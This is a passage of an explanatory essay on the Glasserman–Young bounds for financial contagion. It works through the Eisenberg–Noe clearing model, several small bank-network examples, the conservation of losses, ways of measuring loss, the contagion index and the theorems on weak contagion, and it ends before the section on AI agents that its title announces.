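# How much can a network amplify an initial loss? The Glasserman–Young bounds, what breaks them, and whether they carry over to AI agents

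## How a loss passes from one debtor to the next

Financial contagion is the spread of losses from one financial institution to others through the ties between them. Banks lend to one another, trade derivatives and hold one another's bonds. When one bank cannot pay what it owes, its creditors lose money, and a creditor that loses enough may fail to pay its own creditors. Economists describe such a system as a network, in which each institution is a node and each debt is a link from debtor to creditor. Much of the research is about how much these links add to a loss that comes from outside the banks, such as when households stop paying their mortgages. Paul Glasserman and H. Peyton Young's *How likely is contagion in financial networks?* (2015) gives upper bounds on this effect that can be calculated without knowing the pattern of links. It builds on an older model of how debts settle when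 some debtors cannot pay, from Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe's *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001).

The question became pressing with the financial crisis of 2007–08. The American insurer AIG had sold several large banks guarantees on pools of assets that included subprime mortgages, and over the summer of 2008 it became unable to meet its obligations. The US government provided the money to pay the banks, ostensibly to prevent a cascade of defaults. According to *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016), the official inquiry into the crisis found that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had only an incomplete picture of whom AIG owed, and that before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, nobody could tell who would be owed how much, or when. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) explains the turn towards network models by quoting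 Jean-Claude Trichet, who said in November 2010, as president of the European Central Bank, that "in the face of the crisis, we felt abandoned by conventional tools". Eisenberg and Noe's paper, by then nine years old, already offered a way to trace defaults through a network. In August 2010 people from the financial-data company Bloomberg met staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission to discuss the data needed to measure systemic risk, and a week later one of them emailed the staff a copy of the paper, according to a memorandum, *Meeting with Bloomberg LP* (Bleicher, 2010).

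### The balance sheet and the rules of default

A bank's balance sheet sets what it owns against what it owes, and for the purposes of contagion each side has two parts. On the asset side are the bank's outside assets, written c, which are its claims on households, firms and anyone else who is not a node in the network: mortgages, business loans, securities, cash. Next to them stand its claims on other nodes. On the liability side are debts to outsiders, written b, of which deposits are the familiar case, and debts to other nodes. The difference between the two sides is the bank's net worth, w:

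w = (c + claims on other nodes) − (b + debts to other nodes)

A bank's net worth belongs to its shareholders and acts as its buffer against losses. Debts are fixed sums, so when assets lose value, the loss reduces net worth first, and creditors lose money only once net worth is gone. A bank is insolvent when its assets no longer cover its debts, but it defaults only when it misses a payment, which might not happen for some time. Caccioli notes that models of contagion commonly treat insolvency as default.

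The initial shock is the loss that strikes a node's outside assets before anything passes between nodes. It ranges from zero to c, the total value of those assets. If the shock exceeds a bank's net worth, someone other than the shareholders must bear the rest, and Eisenberg and Noe use three rules from bankruptcy law to determine who. The first is limited liability: a bank pays out no more than it has, and its shareholders need not make up the difference. The second is that shareholders receive nothing until every creditor is paid in full. The third is that creditors share what there is pro rata, so if the assets cover 70 per cent of the debts, each creditor gets 70 per cent of what it is owed. The model also makes the system look safer by assuming, for simplicity, that nothing goes to lawyers or administrators and that a claim keeps its full value until the debtor defaults.

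### Five banks

The working-paper version of *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) illustrates the rules with a network of five banks. The bank at the centre has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outside creditors and 10 to each of the other four banks, 140 in all, so its net worth is 10. Each of the four outer banks has outside assets of 50, is owed 10 by the centre, and owes 55 to outside creditors, so its net worth is 5. The outer banks owe nothing to the centre or to one another.

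Suppose the centre loses 10 of its outside assets. Its net worth falls to zero, but the other banks lose nothing, because its remaining 140 still covers its debts of 140. If it loses 80 instead, it defaults with 70 left, half of what it owes, and every creditor gets half. Each outer bank receives 5 instead of the 10 it expected and now holds 55 against debts of 55. Its shareholders have lost everything, but it can still pay its creditors in full. Any loss above 80 makes all four outer banks default together, since they are identical.

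| Loss at the centre | Centre's remaining assets | Paid on each debt of 10 | Assets of each outer bank (debts: 55) | Banks in default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| 80 | 70 | 5 | 55 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.57 | 53.57 | 5 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5 |

Contagion, meaning defaults at some nodes causing defaults at others, therefore begins just past 80, when the centre has lost more than half of its outside assets. The threshold is this high because most of the loss falls outside the outer banks. Of a loss of 80, the centre's shareholders bear 10 and its outside creditors bear 50. The remaining 20 reaches the outer banks and exactly wipes out their combined net worth.

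This example depends heavily on the pro rata rule. If the centre had to pay its outside creditors in full before it paid any bank, the first 100 of its assets would go to them, and the outer banks would start to default once the loss passed 30. Glasserman and Young acknowledge that models that rank debts to banks below other debts produce more contagion than theirs. They reply that banks, firms and individuals all hold bank debt and bank deposits, so a ranking by type of lender is hard to justify. That seems a fair defence of the rule as an approximation, but real debts do come in several ranks.

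### Debts that run in a circle

The five-bank case is easy because money flows only outwards from the centre, but real debts often run in circles. In a 1999 draft of their paper, which Bleicher attached to the memorandum, Eisenberg and Noe cite the collapse of Kuwait's Al-Manakh stock market in 1982. Traders there had been settling with post-dated cheques, about 29,000 of them, and when share values fell by 40 per cent, the participants' gross debts to one another came to more than four times Kuwait's GDP. When debts are circular, a trader's ability to pay depends on what others pay, which may in turn depend on what that trader pays.

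The 2016 survey by Glasserman and Young has a smaller example with four banks, A, B, C and D. Households owe C 160 and B owes it 100. C owes 100 to A, 100 to D and 50 to outsiders. D owes 150 to A, and A owes 180 to B, so the debts run in a circle. A, B and D each owe outsiders as much as they owe other banks. Net worth is only 10 each for A, B and C, and 4 for D. The initial loss occurs when households pay C only 40 of the 160 they owe.

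If B pays C the full 100 it owes, C has 140 against debts of 250 and pays 56 each to A and D. D then has 260 against debts of 300 and pays A 130. A then has 306 against debts of 360 and pays B 153. That leaves B with 183 against debts of 200, so it can pay C only 91.5, not the 100 assumed at the start. C therefore has 131.5 instead of 140, and every payment has to be recalculated from the lower figure.

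Each lap changes less than the one before, because only 15 per cent of what C fails to pay comes back round to C. A fifth of C's shortfall falls directly on its outside creditors, and at each later bank half of the loss goes to outsiders. C's assets drop by 8.5 on the first lap, about 1.3 on the second and 0.2 on the third, and settle at 130. All four banks are then in default, with A paying out 300, B 180, C 130 and D 256. These payments are consistent because each bank pays out everything it has, and what it has already reflects what the others can pay.

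### The clearing equation

Eisenberg and Noe turned this into a single equation for networks of any size. The version here is the one Glasserman and Young use, which keeps debts to outsiders separate. Write p̄ᵢ for the total that bank i owes to everyone, inside and outside the network, and pᵢ for what it actually pays. Let aⱼᵢ be the share of bank j's total debts that it owes to bank i, and let xᵢ be the initial shock to bank i. Then, for every bank,

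pᵢ = min { p̄ᵢ , cᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ }

Each bank pays what it owes or what it has, whichever is smaller. What it has is its surviving outside assets plus what other banks pay it. A clearing vector is a list of payments, one for each bank, that satisfies this rule for every bank at once. The banks that pay less than they owe (pᵢ < p̄ᵢ) make up the default set, and the amount a bank fails to pay is its shortfall, sᵢ = p̄ᵢ − pᵢ. In the four-bank example the shortfalls are 60 at A, 20 at B, 120 at C and 44 at D.

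It is often handier to write the whole thing in shortfalls:

sᵢ = max { 0 , xᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ sⱼ − wᵢ }

A bank's shortfall is its own shock plus its share of its debtors' shortfalls, minus its net worth, or zero if its net worth covers both losses. Bank C took a shock of 120 and had a net worth of 10, so the shock alone would have left it 110 short. Its actual shortfall was 120, because C's own default caused B to pay C 10 less than it owed.

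A simple iteration solves the equation. It starts by assuming that every bank pays in full and uses the right-hand side to compute what each could then pay. It puts those payments back into the right-hand side and repeats. Payments can only fall from one round to the next, since a bank that receives less can never pay more. They cannot fall below zero, so they approach a limit, and because the right-hand side is continuous, that limit satisfies the equation. A clearing vector therefore always exists. Eisenberg and Noe instead use the fictitious default algorithm. It finds the banks that would default even if everyone else paid, solves for the payments with those banks in default, and repeats with any new defaults until there are none. Each round adds at least one bank to the default set, so there cannot be more rounds than banks. The round in which a bank defaults also shows how far it stood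 from the initial loss.

There can be more than one clearing vector. Suppose two banks owe each other 1 and have no other assets or debts. Each can pay exactly what it receives from the other, so any equal payments from 0 to 1 satisfy the equation. Even a little money from outside removes this ambiguity. In a version of this example in *Strategic Repayment and Latent Fragility in Financial Networks* (2026), each bank also holds a small sum of its own, and the only solution is payment in full.

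Glasserman and Young rule out the ambiguity by assuming that from every bank some chain of debts leads to a bank that owes something to outsiders. Eisenberg and Noe had shown that any two clearing vectors must leave every bank with the same equity. The difference d between two such vectors must therefore satisfy d = dA, where A is the table of shares aᵢⱼ. If d were not zero, it would be a change in payments that circulates through the network forever without shrinking. But under Glasserman and Young's assumption, some of any such change escapes to outsiders, as 85 per cent did on each lap of the four-bank circle, so the two vectors must be the same. (In matrix terms, the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1 in size.) The assumption is mild, because nearly all real banks have depositors or other outside creditors.

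Eisenberg and Noe originally guaranteed a single solution with a different condition, which requires that if you follow the debts from any bank, at least one bank along the way has outside resources. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), a later paper with the same title as theirs, replaces this condition with the convention that banks pay nothing if no money comes in from outside, because nobody could then make the first payment. When there are several solutions, there is always a largest and a smallest one. The iteration from full payment finds the largest, and *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (2026) gives an efficient method for finding the smallest.

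### Leverage and connectivity

Two ratios describe a bank's position relative to the rest of the network. The first, outside leverage (λ), is outside assets divided by net worth. In the five-bank example, it is 150/10 = 15 for the centre and 50/5 = 10 for each outer bank. Even if every other bank pays it in full, a bank defaults once it loses more than 1/λ of its outside assets, which is a fifteenth for the centre and a tenth for each outer bank. The leverage that bankers usually quote counts all assets. An outer bank has total assets of 60, including its claims on the centre, so its total leverage is 12. Outside leverage is more useful here because initial shocks hit only outside assets.

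Financial connectivity, β, is the share of a bank's liabilities that it owes to other nodes:

β = (p̄ − b) / p̄

The centre owes 40 of its 140 inside the network, so its β is 2/7. For every 7 it falls short, the other banks lose 2 and outsiders lose 5. The outer banks could survive a shortfall of 70 at the centre because their share of the loss would be 20, which equals their combined net worth. The outer banks have a β of zero, so if they fail, only their outside creditors lose money.

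β depends on how much a bank owes other banks, not on how many banks it owes. A bank that borrows 40 from one other bank has the same connectivity as one that borrows 10 from each of four, although the single lender is in much more danger than any of the four. Glasserman and Young also give a variant of the example in which the four outer banks owe one another an amount y in a ring. Each outer bank gains a claim of y and a debt of y, so no bank's net worth changes, but the outer banks' connectivity rises from zero to y/(55 + y). If y is 55, half of any shortfall at an outer bank would fall on its neighbour.

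### What a bound is good for

Anyone who knew every debt in the system could use the clearing equation to calculate the effect of a shock directly, without the bounds, but hardly anyone has that information. Glasserman and Young write that the public and the banks themselves never have full details of who owes whom, that even regulators rarely do, and that these details change constantly. The European Banking Authority's data, for instance, give totals for each bank but not the individual debts between banks. *Network Contagion Dynamics in European Banking* (2025) uses these data, so it has to estimate who lends to whom. It also has to assume what share of a bank's assets is lending to other banks, and it uses 5 per cent, with tests of values between 1 and 10 per cent.

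Supervisors are better placed than they were in 2008. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (Aarab, Gottron and colleagues at the European Central Bank, 2023) maps actual exposures among the euro area's significant banking groups, of which there were 114 in June 2021. The researchers had to combine records of loans, securities holdings and short-term secured borrowing that used different definitions, reporting frequencies and identifiers for the same bank. The resulting map shows the system at the end of a single month.

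Researchers without such access usually estimate the missing exposures. A common method takes each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks and spreads the amounts as evenly as the totals allow, but this also dilutes losses. According to Glasserman and Young, the economist Paolo Mistrulli compared the method with the true exposures of Italian banks and found that the estimated network had too many links, and that it understated the severity of contagion unless creditors were assumed to lose a very large part of their claims in a default.

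The Glasserman–Young bound removes the need to guess who owes what to whom. It requires four figures for each bank: its claims and its liabilities, both inside and outside the network. Public sources supply good approximations of all four. The bound holds for every pattern of debts compatible with those figures, including the true one, which nobody can see. It may be well above the damage the true network would produce, so a high bound proves little, but a low one shows that the damage from unpaid debts is limited.

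## Which losses are counted, and why the answer depends on it

Suppose the bank at the centre of the five-bank network loses 100 of its outside assets. It then pays its creditors 90 less than it owes them. The four outer banks are among those creditors, and they in turn pay 5.7 less than they owe. These three figures add up to 195.7, almost twice the initial shock. Yet the banks' shareholders and the creditors outside the network, who bear the final losses, have lost exactly 100 between them, the same amount as the shock. Both totals are correct, but the first counts part of the same loss again each time banks pay less than they owe.

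### Where a loss ends up

A bank's owners lose whatever hits the bank, minus whatever the bank passes on to its creditors. What hits bank i is its own shock, xᵢ, plus its share of its debtors' shortfalls. What it passes on is its own shortfall, sᵢ. The owners' loss, ℓᵢ, is therefore

ℓᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ sⱼ − sᵢ

Now add up these losses over all the banks. Bank j's shortfall enters the sum twice. It enters once as a loss to the banks that lent to j, which hold a fraction βⱼ of its debts and so lose βⱼsⱼ. It enters again, with a minus sign, as the loss that j's own owners escaped. What remains is −(1 − βⱼ)sⱼ, and (1 − βⱼ)sⱼ is just what j's outside creditors lose. Moving that term to the other side gives

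Σᵢ ℓᵢ + Σᵢ (1 − βᵢ) sᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢ

Losses to owners plus losses to outside creditors equal the initial shock, for any shock and any pattern of debts. Debts between banks cancel out because each is one bank's asset and another's liability, so the network affects who bears the loss but not the total.

The five-bank example confirms this:

| Loss at the centre | Centre's owners | Outer banks' owners | Outside creditors | Total |
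|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 8.6 | 21.4 | 40 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |

Once the loss exceeds 80, the owners have nothing left to lose, so outside creditors bear every further unit. Of the 20-unit difference between the last two rows, 14.3 falls on the centre's outside creditors and 5.7 on the outer banks' outside creditors.

Debts that run in a circle don't change the total lost by owners and outside creditors. In the four-bank example, where C lost 120, the owners of the four banks lost their combined net worth of 34, and the outside creditors lost 86 (30 at A, 10 at B, 24 at C and 22 at D), for a total of 120.

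Bankruptcy costs, which the basic model leaves out, are the first thing to break the identity, because creditors never receive that money.

### Is the network just one big bank?

Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico (2016), in *Rethinking Financial Contagion*, call this property the conservation of losses. They compare banks to connected vessels, in which water that overflows from one runs into the next and the total stays the same. Eisenberg and Noe had already remarked in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* that "the financial system is conservative, neither creating nor destroying value". But Visentin and colleagues think that later researchers often missed what follows from this. Many studies used the basic model to simulate contagion in national banking systems and found very little. Visentin and colleagues attribute this result to the model itself, which rules out amplification by construction.

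They illustrate the point with three networks of four banks. In each, one bank has outside assets of 80 and owes 60 to outsiders and 15 to other banks, so its net worth is 5. The other three have a net worth of 10 each. The first bank loses 8, which is 3 more than its net worth. Since a fifth of its debts are to other banks, those banks bear a fifth of the excess, or 0.6. In two of the networks a single lender bears all 0.6, and in the third all three lenders share it. In every case the owners of the four banks lose 5.6 in total, or 16 per cent of their combined net worth.

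Visentin and colleagues conclude from results like these that the basic model treats the banking system as a single merged bank, whose internal debts are irrelevant. This is right about the total loss, and also about the owners' losses if the banks have no outside creditors, since the owners then bear everything. But real banks have outside creditors, and the merged bank can understate their losses. If the five banks were one, its net worth would be 30, and a loss of 40 would cost outside creditors 10. In the actual network it costs them 21.4, because the outer banks' owners lose only through what their banks lent to the centre, whereas a merged bank would use up all its net worth before any creditor lost anything.

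The pattern of debts can matter too, once a second bank defaults. Suppose the centre owed its 40 to one outer bank instead of 10 to each of four, and every bank's net worth stayed the same. After a loss of 80 at the centre, the single lender would lose 20. Its owners could bear only 5 of that, so its outside creditors would lose 15. Across the network, the total loss would still be 80, but the owners would lose 15 and the outside creditors 65, instead of 30 and 50.

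Conservation does limit how much banks' owners can lose through the links. Each bank that the initial shock bankrupts directly has an excess loss of xᵢ − wᵢ, and at least a fraction 1 − βᵢ of that excess leaves the network for good. Visentin and colleagues show that owners' further loss, beyond what the shock itself costs them, is at most the sum of βᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ) over these banks. In the five-bank network, this limit is 20 for a shock of 80, and the outer banks' owners lose exactly that. For a shock of 100, the limit is 25.7, but they still lose only 20 because that is all they had.

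### Cutting the links

Measuring how much a network adds to a loss requires a comparison with what would have happened without the network. Simply deleting the debts between banks would make the comparison unfair, because it would also change the banks' net worth. Without its debts of 40 to the outer banks, the centre would have a net worth of 50 instead of 10. Without its claim of 10, each outer bank would have outside assets of 50 against debts of 55, so it would be insolvent before any shock.

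Glasserman and Young therefore replace the deleted debts with fictitious items that leave every bank's net worth unchanged. If a bank's outside assets minus its outside debts come to less than its original net worth, it receives a fictitious asset to make up the difference, and if they come to more, it receives a fictitious liability. The centre thus gets a fictitious debt of 40 and each outer bank a fictitious asset of 10. The fictitious assets are perfectly safe, and the fictitious debts rank equally with all the others. The same shocks strike the same outside assets in both systems, so each bank is exactly as likely as before to default from its own losses, but banks no longer pass losses on to each other.

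This comparison isolates the effect of the links well, but it does not describe what would happen if banks stopped lending to one another. They would then hold different assets, with risks of their own. The comparison therefore cannot show whether lending between banks is good overall.

### Five ways to count the same shock

Glasserman and Young found no commonly accepted measure of systemic damage in earlier work. Some researchers had counted the waves of default that a shock sets off, some the loss of bank capital, and some only the losses of households and firms outside the network. They chose a broader measure. It adds the initial shock to the shortfalls of all banks, including what banks fail to pay one another:

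L(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ + Σᵢ sᵢ

For a shock of 100 at the centre, the shortfalls come to 95.7 with the links (90 at the centre and 5.7 at the outer banks) and 90 without them. The total is 195.7 in one case and 190 in the other, so the links add about 3 per cent. Here is how the other measures compare:

| Measure, for a shock of 100 at the centre | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Waves of default | 2 | 1 |
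| Loss to banks' owners | 30 | 10 |
| Loss to creditors outside the network | 70 | 90 |
| Owners and outside creditors together | 100 | 100 |
| Initial shock plus all shortfalls | 195.7 | 190 |

Depending on the row, the network triples the damage, reduces it by more than a fifth, leaves it unchanged or raises it slightly.

The fall from 90 to 70 occurs because the 90 includes losses to imaginary creditors. Without the links, the 40 that the centre owed to banks is treated as a debt to imaginary outsiders, who lose 25.7 of it. The real outside creditors of the five banks lose 64.3 without the links and 70 with them. With the links, the 25.7 loss falls on the outer banks instead, whose owners absorb 20 and whose outside creditors bear the other 5.7. If the imaginary creditors count as outsiders, the links can never increase outsiders' losses in any network, because the total loss is fixed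 and owners always lose at least as much with the links as without them.

The percentage in the last row also depends on the base. In proving their bound on expected losses, Glasserman and Young use a slightly smaller total. They count only the part of the initial shock that each bank's own net worth absorbs, and then add all the shortfalls. For the same shock, this gives 10 + 95.7 = 105.7 with the links and 10 + 90 = 100 without them. The links still add 5.7, but this is now 5.7 per cent instead of 3. The amount added is always the same under both methods, while the base is always smaller under this one, so any upper bound on this percentage also applies to the other.

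The choice of base hardly matters in the five-bank network, because losses stop after two steps, but it matters in the four-bank circle, where they keep going. There the initial shock was 120 and the shortfalls came to 244, for a total of 364. Without the links, only C would have defaulted, with a shortfall of 110, and the total would have been 230. The links therefore add 134, which is 58 per cent of the broad base of 230 and 112 per cent of the lean base of 120. The combined loss of owners and outside creditors is 120 with or without the links. These results are consistent with a low bound on expected losses, because expected losses average over shocks of every size, including the many that bankrupt nobody.

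### Should debts between banks count?

The argument for counting losses on contracts between banks is that the contracts are useful. Banks lend to one another to cope with withdrawals they cannot predict, and they trade derivatives to shed interest rate and currency risks. If the other party to such a contract fails, the bank is left with a risk it had paid to shed. Glasserman and Young think these transactions have value, so a write-down of one is a real loss, although their model leaves out what the contracts are for.

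The argument against this measure is that it counts the same money more than once. In the five-bank example, the 5.7 that the outer banks' creditors lose appears three times in the total of 195.7: as part of the centre's lost assets, as part of what the centre fails to pay the outer banks, and as what the outer banks fail to pay. Debts between banks are a little like the flour that a baker buys. A baker who loses a sack of flour is worse off, but national accountants don't count the flour separately in GDP because the price of the bread already includes it.

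The variant in which the outer banks owe one another an amount y in a ring shows how much the two counts can differ. After the same shock of 100, the outer banks' shortfalls total 5.7 with no ring, 11.4 if y is 55, and 62.9 if y is 550. The last figure brings the broad measure to 252.9, a third more than without any links. Yet the outer banks' owners lose 20 and their outside creditors 5.7 in all three cases. The four banks could cancel the whole ring before the shock and nobody's final loss would change. Glasserman and Young describe this growth as the deepening of a crisis, as opposed to its widening. No further bank defaults, but the shortfalls of those already in default grow because they owe one another money.

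The objection seems right if the aim is to measure how much worse off people are. The harm done when a hedge or a credit line fails may be very different in size from the write-down, and the model has no separate figure for it. But the broad measure is meant to support an upper limit, and overcounting does no harm there. Glasserman and Young accept that the measure may overstate the losses it attributes to the network, and note that leaving out debts between banks would give a smaller bound. A low bound on the broad measure is more informative, though, because that measure could have come out high. Counting only the final losses of owners and outside creditors would leave nothing to bound, since the network adds zero to those losses whatever the shock.

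Totals of this kind do not show how many banks fail, however. In the shock of 100, the links added only 3 per cent to the write-downs but caused four of the five defaults.

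## How many others one failure can bring down

Glasserman and Young's first bound gives an upper limit on the probability that a loss at one bank causes all the banks in any given group of others to default. It applies when every other bank's outside assets keep their value. The limit holds whether the banks in the group lent to the first bank directly or the losses reach them through banks in between.

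### The bound

Bank i takes a shock Xᵢ, whose size nobody knows in advance. D is any set of other banks, and W is their combined net worth. If no bank is in default beforehand, then by Proposition 1 of Glasserman and Young,

P(every bank in D defaults) ≤ P(Xᵢ ≥ wᵢ + W/βᵢ)

The shock must exceed bank i's own net worth by W/βᵢ. W is divided by βᵢ because other banks bear only a share βᵢ of whatever bank i fails to pay. For the centre of the five-bank network, 1/β is 3.5, so the threshold for all four outer banks is 10 + 3.5 × 20 = 80, the same figure as before.

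A bank cannot lose more outside assets than it has. If the threshold is higher than cᵢ, bank i cannot bring down all of D, however likely large losses are. Rearranging the terms, this is the case whenever

W > βᵢ(cᵢ − wᵢ) = wᵢβᵢ(λᵢ − 1)

The right-hand side is bank i's contagion index. For the centre it is 2/7 × 140 = 40, twice the combined net worth of the four outer banks, so contagion to all four is possible. It would become impossible if their combined net worth rose above 40, for instance if each owed outsiders 6 less. The index also limits how many banks can fail, so if each has a net worth of 5, the centre can bring down at most eight, however many such banks there are and whoever lends to whom.

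### Why it holds

The proof uses little beyond the last section's result that the losses of owners and outside creditors add up to the initial shock. Suppose a shock to bank i brings down every bank in D. Then bank i must default too, since otherwise it would have paid everyone in full and no other bank would have lost anything.

Shareholders come last in line, so the owners of a bank in default have lost everything: wᵢ at bank i and W at the banks in D. Bank i's outside creditors have lost their share of its shortfall, (1 − βᵢ)sᵢ. Other people may have lost money as well, but all the losses together equal the shock, so

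Xᵢ ≥ wᵢ + W + (1 − βᵢ)sᵢ

Limited liability now gives a minimum for sᵢ. Bank i's owners bear no more than wᵢ, which leaves at least Xᵢ − wᵢ for its creditors. The shortfall may be larger than that if other banks' defaults cost bank i money in turn. Putting the minimum in place of sᵢ gives

Xᵢ − wᵢ ≥ W + (1 − βᵢ)(Xᵢ − wᵢ), and therefore βᵢ(Xᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ W

This is the threshold in the proposition. All of D can default only if the shock is at least this large, so the probability that they all default cannot exceed the probability of such a shock.

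The term with 1 − βᵢ accounts for the losses that fall on outside creditors, and it depends on the pro rata rule. If the centre paid those creditors first, the term would disappear, which is why the threshold fell to 30 in that case.

### How much room the bound leaves

The proof leaves out some losses, including those of outside creditors at every bank except i. It also takes no account of how much each bank in D lent. The threshold can therefore be well below the loss that would really be necessary:

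| Source and targets | Threshold in the bound | Loss actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Centre to all four outer banks | 80 | 80 |
| Centre to one particular outer bank | 27.5 | 80 |
| Bank C to A, B and D in the four-bank circle | 40 | 63.3 |

The bound is exact for the four outer banks together because they lent the centre equal amounts and have equal net worth, so the same loss wipes out the net worth of all four. For a single outer bank, with a net worth of 5, the bound gives a threshold of 10 + 3.5 × 5 = 27.5. The actual threshold is higher because the bank lent the centre only 10 of the 40, so it bears only a quarter of what the banks lose. But the bound must also hold for a network in which that bank lent the whole 40, and there a loss of 27.5 would wipe out its net worth. In the four-bank circle, the gap arises because half of what A and D fail to pay goes to outsiders, while the proof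 counts only the leak at C.

### What goes into the index

*Systemic Importance Indicators for 33 U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Allahrakha, Glasserman and Young, 2015) explains why the index multiplies three factors. A larger bank has more to pass on when it defaults, a more leveraged bank defaults more easily, and a better-connected bank passes a larger share of its shortfall to other banks. If any one factor is close to zero, the other two hardly matter. The Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, publishes the index every quarter in its *Bank Systemic Risk Monitor* for the largest banks operating in the United States.

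Net worth protects a bank against default, but it makes the index larger here because the formula holds leverage fixed, so a bank with twice the net worth also has twice the outside assets. The form βᵢ(cᵢ − wᵢ) shows that if outside assets and connectivity stay the same, more net worth means a lower index.

Glasserman and Young describe the index as the amount a bank has borrowed from other financial institutions. This is exact for the centre, which owes the outer banks 40 and has no claims on them. For a bank that also lends within the network, the amount borrowed is higher than the index. Bank A in the four-bank circle owes B 180, but its index is only 55 because most of its assets are claims on C and D, which a shock to A's outside assets does not affect.

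### Weak contagion

The threshold alone does not show how likely contagion is. For that one needs the probabilities of losses of different sizes, and estimates of very large losses are unreliable. Glasserman and Young avoid part of the difficulty by making a comparison. As Glasserman and Young put it in the first version of their paper, contagion is weak if it is no more likely than the same defaults from independent direct shocks. So the probability that bank i's loss topples all of D has to be no greater than the probability that bank i and every bank in D each lose more than their own net worth, with no help from the network. By Proposition 1, this is true whenever

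P(Xᵢ ≥ wᵢ + W/βᵢ) ≤ P(Xᵢ > wᵢ) × (the product of P(Xⱼ > wⱼ) over all j in D)

Comparing the two sides requires an assumption about the shocks. Theorem 1 assumes that each bank loses a random fraction of its outside assets, and that these fractions are independent and follow the same beta distribution. A beta distribution describes a quantity y between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to y^(p−1)(1 − y)^(q−1), and the theorem covers all p and q of at least 1. Glasserman and Young consider p = 1 with q above 1 the most realistic choice, because small losses are then more common than large ones. In that case the chance of losing more than a fraction y is (1 − y)^q, and the average fraction lost is 1/(1 + q), so a higher q means safer assets.

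Under these assumptions, contagion from i to D is weak if

λ̃ × w̄ ≥ wᵢβᵢ(λᵢ − 1)

Here w̄ is the average net worth of the banks in D, and λ̃ is the harmonic mean of their outside leverage (one divided by the average of 1/λⱼ). The left-hand side equals W divided by the sum of the 1/λⱼ, which is an average of the outside assets of the banks in D, with more weight on those with lower leverage. Contagion is therefore weak if this average is at least as large as the source's contagion index. In the five-bank network, the average is 50 and the index is 40, so contagion is weak.

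The proof is easiest when all loss fractions are equally likely (p = q = 1). A bank defaults directly if it loses more than a fraction 1/λ of its outside assets, which has probability 1 − 1/λ. Multiplying these probabilities over the banks in D gives at least 1 − Σ 1/λⱼ, so direct shocks produce all the defaults, including bank i's, with a probability of at least

(1 − 1/λᵢ)(1 − Σ 1/λⱼ)

If the threshold is within bank i's outside assets, contagion has a probability of at most

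1 − 1/λᵢ − W/(βᵢcᵢ)

This is the smaller of the two if W/(βᵢcᵢ) ≥ (1 − 1/λᵢ) Σ 1/λⱼ, and multiplying both sides by βᵢcᵢ gives the theorem's condition. For p = 1 and a higher q, each probability is the old one raised to the power q, so the same one is larger. A known inequality for beta distributions covers the remaining cases.

In the five-bank network, the probability of contagion from the centre to all the other banks is (7/15)^q, or about 0.47^q, and the probability of five direct defaults is 0.61^q. Glasserman and Young show in their survey that q = 19 closely matches one of the loss distributions behind international capital rules. At q = 19, the chance of contagion is about 1 in 1.9 million and the chance of five direct defaults is about 1 in 11,000.

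### Equal banks and unequal ones

If all banks have the same outside assets c, contagion is weak from any bank to any group of others in any network, even if the banks differ in leverage and connectivity. The average on the left is then c, and the contagion index on the right is βᵢ(c − wᵢ), which cannot be more than c because βᵢ is at most 1. The bound holds because a bank cannot pass on more than it has, and here no bank has more outside assets than any other.

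Contagion can be stronger than direct default only if the source is large compared with its targets. Suppose every item on the centre's balance sheet doubles, so that it has outside assets of 300 and owes each outer bank 20. The outer banks keep their outside assets of 50 and their net worth of 5. The centre's index is now 80, above 50, and a loss of 90, or 30 per cent of its outside assets, is enough to bring down all four outer banks. The chance of that is 0.70^q, while the chance of five direct defaults is still 0.61^q.

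High leverage and high connectivity also raise the index, but never above the source's outside assets. A bank that is much smaller than its creditors therefore poses little threat of this kind, even if it owes all its debt to them.

### Larger losses

Under these beta distributions, a bank has no chance of losing all its outside assets at once. Theorem 2 allows for this by letting the shock be of any size and capping the bank's loss at the value of its outside assets. Relative to outside assets, the shocks are again independent and identically distributed, and their distribution can be any with an increasing failure rate. The condition for weak contagion is slightly stricter, with wᵢβᵢλᵢ, or βᵢcᵢ, in place of the contagion index.

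The term comes from the study of how machines wear out. Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, define the failure rate as the probability that a machine which has survived to a given age breaks down at that age. If this rate rises with age, old machines have less life left than new ones. For shocks, the size of the loss takes the place of age. Once a loss has reached 10 per cent of a bank's assets, the chance that it grows by another 10 points is no greater than the chance that a loss reaches 10 per cent at all. Bagnoli and Bergstrom prove that every distribution with a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards, has this property. Normal and uniform distributions are examples.

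The property matters because contagion requires one very large loss at one bank, whereas direct defaults require moderate losses at several. With an increasing failure rate, a single loss of 30 per cent is no more likely than three independent losses of 10 per cent each. So contagion is weak whenever the fraction that bank i must lose to cause it is at least the sum of the fractions that all the banks would each have to lose to default directly. This reduces to the condition of Theorem 2, which banks with equal outside assets again satisfy in every network.

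The exponential distribution is the borderline case, because its failure rate is constant. Suppose the shocks at the five banks are independent and exponential, each with a mean of 10 in money terms. Contagion needs a loss of 80 at the centre, which has about a 1 in 3,000 chance. Direct defaults need a loss of 10 at the centre and 5 at each outer bank, 30 in all, which has about a 1 in 20 chance. The difference of 50 is what the centre's outside creditors lose. If the centre had no outside creditors and owed all its debts to the outer banks, contagion would also need a loss of 30 and would be as likely as direct defaults. With heavy-tailed shocks, for which the failure rate falls as losses grow, contagion can become more likely than direct defaults.

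### What a weak effect can still do

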